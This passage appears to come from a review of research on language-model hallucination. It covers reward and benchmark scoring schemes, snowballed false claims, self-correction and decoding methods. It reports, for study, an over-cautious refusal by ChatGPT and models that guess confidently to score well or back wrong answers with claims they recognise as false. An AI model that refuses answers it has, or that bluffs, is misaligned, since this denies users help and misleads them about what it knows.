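Zhang and colleagues also regard reinforcement learning as a remedy. They report that OpenAI used synthetic examples of hallucination to train GPT-4's reward model, and that reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from about 30% to 60%. Whether such training reduces hallucination depends on what it rewards. Goldberg argues that made-up answers will usually be wrong and so score badly, which should teach the model to rely on what it knows or decline to answer. But training can't reward refusals if the model never says "I don't know", so he suggests first teaching it some refusals by imitation.

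The survey prints an example of such a reward scheme, which it credits to Schulman. A confident correct answer earns 1 and a hedged correct answer 0.5. Declining earns 0. A hedged wrong answer costs 2 and a confident wrong answer costs 4. If the model has a probability p of being right, it can expect:

confident answer: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

hedged answer: p × 0.5 − (1 − p) × 2 = 2.5p − 2

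The second result is exactly half the first, and both are zero at p = 0.8. A confident answer scores highest when p is above 0.8, and declining scores highest when p is below it. At p = 0.9, for example, a confident answer scores 0.5 and a hedged one 0.25, while at p = 0.6 they score −1 and −0.5. Hedging is never the best choice, although Zhang and colleagues say the scheme should encourage models to express uncertainty. Reducing the penalty for a hedged wrong answer to 1 would fix this, because hedging would then score 1.5p − 1 and be the best choice for p between about 0.67 and 0.86. Both versions also require the model to estimate p reasonably well, which chat models often fail to do.

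Most tests of language models use a different scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0. The expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right, so a guess with any chance of being right beats declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists after later training, since developers optimise their models to do well on such tests. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. They did not train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

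The refusal experiment shows how much the choice matters. The table below applies both schemes to Gekhman and colleagues' two models at the early stopping point and counts every answer as confident.

| Unknown training questions paired with | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score, wrong = 0 | Average score, wrong = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 0.43 | −1.85 |
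| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 0.36 | −0.53 |

The refusing model gives fewer than half as many wrong answers, yet it ranks lower under the usual scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing tests, then deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for declining. A threshold of 80% gives a deduction of 4 points, the same as the penalty for a confident wrong answer in Schulman's scheme. The right threshold depends on the use, and they accept that any choice may be somewhat arbitrary.

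Penalties can also make a model too cautious. The refusing model gave almost seven fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can have this effect, citing a July 2023 conversation with ChatGPT. The model described a film called "The Only Thing" as a drama and gave a plot, but when asked for the genre, it said it knew of no such film. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to give an answer the model already had. But they do not say whether they checked the plot, and the refusal was the better reply if the model had invented it.

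## Early mistakes and random sampling during generation

A language model sometimes makes a false claim in one answer but rejects the same claim when asked about it separately. A lack of knowledge cannot fully explain this, though Zheng, Huang, Chang and others blame it for many errors. Yue Zhang and colleagues trace such claims to the way a model generates text. This is their fourth source of hallucination, and it covers both early mistakes and random sampling.

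### False claims that a model can recognise

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Muru Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number was prime. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another.

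When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said it was not, because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call the false factorisation a snowballed hallucination, because the model made the claim to support a wrong answer but rejected it when asked about it alone. They did not count false claims that the model still accepted when asked about them separately.

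| Model | Questions | Wrong answers | False supporting claims later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Primes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| ChatGPT | Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| ChatGPT | Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 answered 16.6% of questions correctly and recognised 87.03% of its false claims. ChatGPT answered 39.87% correctly and recognised 67.37%. (The paper's count for ChatGPT on senators, 98 of 153, works out at 64.1%, so that entry and the average may be slightly too high.)

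Muru Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions. The first is that the model states an answer before explaining it. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. People usually answer yes-or-no questions in this order, and fine-tuning on example answers may strengthen this tendency.

The second condition is that the question takes several steps to work out. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Finding a route means following one flight after another, and theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal suggests that a model cannot do this in a single step once the problem is large enough. The same applies to testing whether a large number is prime, though the argument does not cover the senator questions. The model therefore produces "Yes" or "No" before it can work out the answer. If that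 word is wrong, it stays in the text, and a false factorisation becomes a natural way to continue.

The design has a weakness, because every question in a set has the same correct answer. Every number was prime, and no senator or route met the conditions. The researchers chose this so that each wrong answer would come with a false claim they could check. But a model that answered "No" to every question about primes, without any calculation, would score zero and appear to have failed at the reasoning. GPT-4 scored far below chance on all three sets, so it probably favoured one answer for each kind of question. Adding some non-prime numbers would have shown whether its answers about primes depended on the number.

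The follow-up questions about primes have the same problem. The correct reply to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" and every question like it was "No", so a model that habitually said "No" would seem to recognise its errors. Such a habit cannot explain all the results, because ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, and GPT-4 sometimes supplied the correct fact, for example that Senator John P. Hale had attended Bowdoin College, not the University of Pennsylvania. The design therefore leaves more doubt about why the first answers were wrong than about whether the models contradicted themselves.

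Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. An early error in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong "Yes" or "No". In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then made up a third and used it in the route.

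### Ordinary factual questions

Muru Zhang and colleagues chose questions likely to cause snowballing, so their percentages do not measure how common it is elsewhere. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) studied snowballing in answers to obscure questions from SimpleQA. They collected 111 answers from three chat models in which the model built further claims on a wrong fact. They then replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the early mistake affected what followed.

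However, replacing the mistake with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When asked the original question afresh, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. Most of the first errors therefore came from missing knowledge, not from suppressing a correct answer to stay consistent. But Sadi and colleagues did not ask the models whether the later claims were true, as was done in the snowballing experiments. A model may be able to reject a false detail without knowing the correct answer.

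Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, also found that models recognised few of their ordinary mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in mathematical and factual answers and presented them as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, far below the 87% GPT-4 caught in the study by Muru Zhang's team. The rates differ partly because Tsui's models had to find the error themselves, whereas Zhang's team asked about the exact false claim.

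Mistakes tend to cluster in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The pattern also held within answers that contained both kinds of claim, although it could arise because some parts of a topic are harder than others.

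Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but they still made fewer errors. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50%.

### Models trained to reason before answering

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Tsui's main experiment suggests that this training helps models correct themselves. It placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the correct result. The "blind spot" is the proportion of this success that disappears when the error is the model's own:

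blind spot = 1 − (success with its own error ÷ success with the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen models without reasoning training, and was small or negative for reasoning models. On school mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 68.9%. A version of the model trained further on another model's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own answer and 88.9% of errors in the user's message.

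The ordinary models were often able to correct themselves but did not. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to fine-tuning examples, which mostly show polished answers and seldom show anyone noticing a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how mistakes earlier in a conversation affect a model's later answers. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They also rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched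 on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why.

Reasoning models recover less well when the error is inside their current reasoning. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started two models' reasoning with correct worked solutions to competition mathematics problems, then changed the answers in those solutions by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. On a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, eight reasoning models lost at most 11.4%, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of error.

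Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a similar pattern to the snowballing experiments. Their models could usually identify a passage of reasoning that addressed a different question, but often continued with it when the researchers inserted it into the models' own reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably when the inserted passage contained a wrong solution, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when they reasoned from scratch.

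The researchers supplied the errors in these experiments, and those errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines a small reasoning model's own mistakes on competition mathematics. These mistakes often began early and spread through steps that each seemed to follow from the last, though the model could sometimes still recover from the same point.

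False information in the prompt also affects more recent models. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions. Replacing true background information with false information lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, but its answers averaged only about 45 tokens, so this is only weak evidence of how well it could do with long written reasoning.

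Better self-correction also does not necessarily reduce hallucinations overall. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more than other models.

### Random sampling

The survey's claim about random sampling concerns a different mechanism from snowballing. Muru Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments, so snowballing occurred without any random choice of tokens. They also tried raising the temperature to 0.9, which gives less probable tokens a better chance, but this did little to prevent snowballing. GPT-4's error rate was 81.7%, compared with 83.4% under greedy decoding, and it recognised 84.9% of its false claims, compared with 87.0%.

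Sampling can still introduce its own errors. In top-k sampling, the software draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, it draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a model again gives "Dulce" a probability of 0.6 and "Urraca" 0.3, setting p to 0.9 keeps both names, and the software picks "Urraca" one time in three.

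The survey cites a 2022 study by Lee and co-authors, who found that nucleus sampling produced less factual text than greedy decoding. They proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling, which reduces p as a sentence goes on:

p at token t = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a number below 1 that sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lowest value allowed. The idea is that variety does less harm at the start of a sentence, before the words have narrowed down what would be true. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the limit at the seventh token is about 0.48. If each word is one token, the name in "The mother of Afonso II was Dulce" is the seventh. The probability of "Dulce", 0.6, exceeds the limit by itself, so the method excludes "Urraca". If the model had given "Urraca" the 0.6, the method would exclude the correct name instead.

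The survey's other evidence is a 2024 comparison by Shi and co-authors, in which greedy decoding did better than sampling on several benchmarks. Yue Zhang and colleagues do not give figures for either study or name the benchmarks in the 2024 one. A lower benchmark score can have causes other than hallucination, so the comparison is weaker support than a direct measure of factual errors.

### Choosing one token at a time

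Greedy decoding can go wrong too, because the most likely next token does not always lead to the best answer. The survey credits this point to a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell. Suppose that after "The mother of Afonso II was", a model gives "Queen" a probability of 0.6 and "Dulce" 0.4. After "Queen", it gives "Urraca" 0.5, "Dulce" 0.3 and other names 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "Queen" and then "Urraca", an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. "Dulce" alone has a probability of 0.40, and "Queen Dulce" adds another 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Greedy decoding would therefore always name the wrong woman, while sampling from the full probabilities would name the right one 58% of the time.

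Beam search might avoid this error by keeping several partial answers and comparing their total probabilities. Muru Zhang and colleagues thought it could also reduce snowballing, but they could not test this with OpenAI's software.

Azaria and Mitchell also built the classifier that could often tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Its success would fit the snowballing results and Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models can partly judge their own answers. But a classifier that works on one set of statements may fail on another. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) left trained detectors like this one out of their experiments because such detectors have a limited ability to generalise across tasks and subjects.

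In tests, hallucination detectors that need no special training became less reliable when the model reasoned before answering. On one set of science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. But when the probabilities of its answers were used to identify the wrong ones, the score fell from 86.0 to 77.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In further tests, reasoning weakened detectors that use internal activity or the model's stated certainty more than it weakened those that compare repeated answers. The model also gave its remaining wrong answers with more confidence when it reasoned first.
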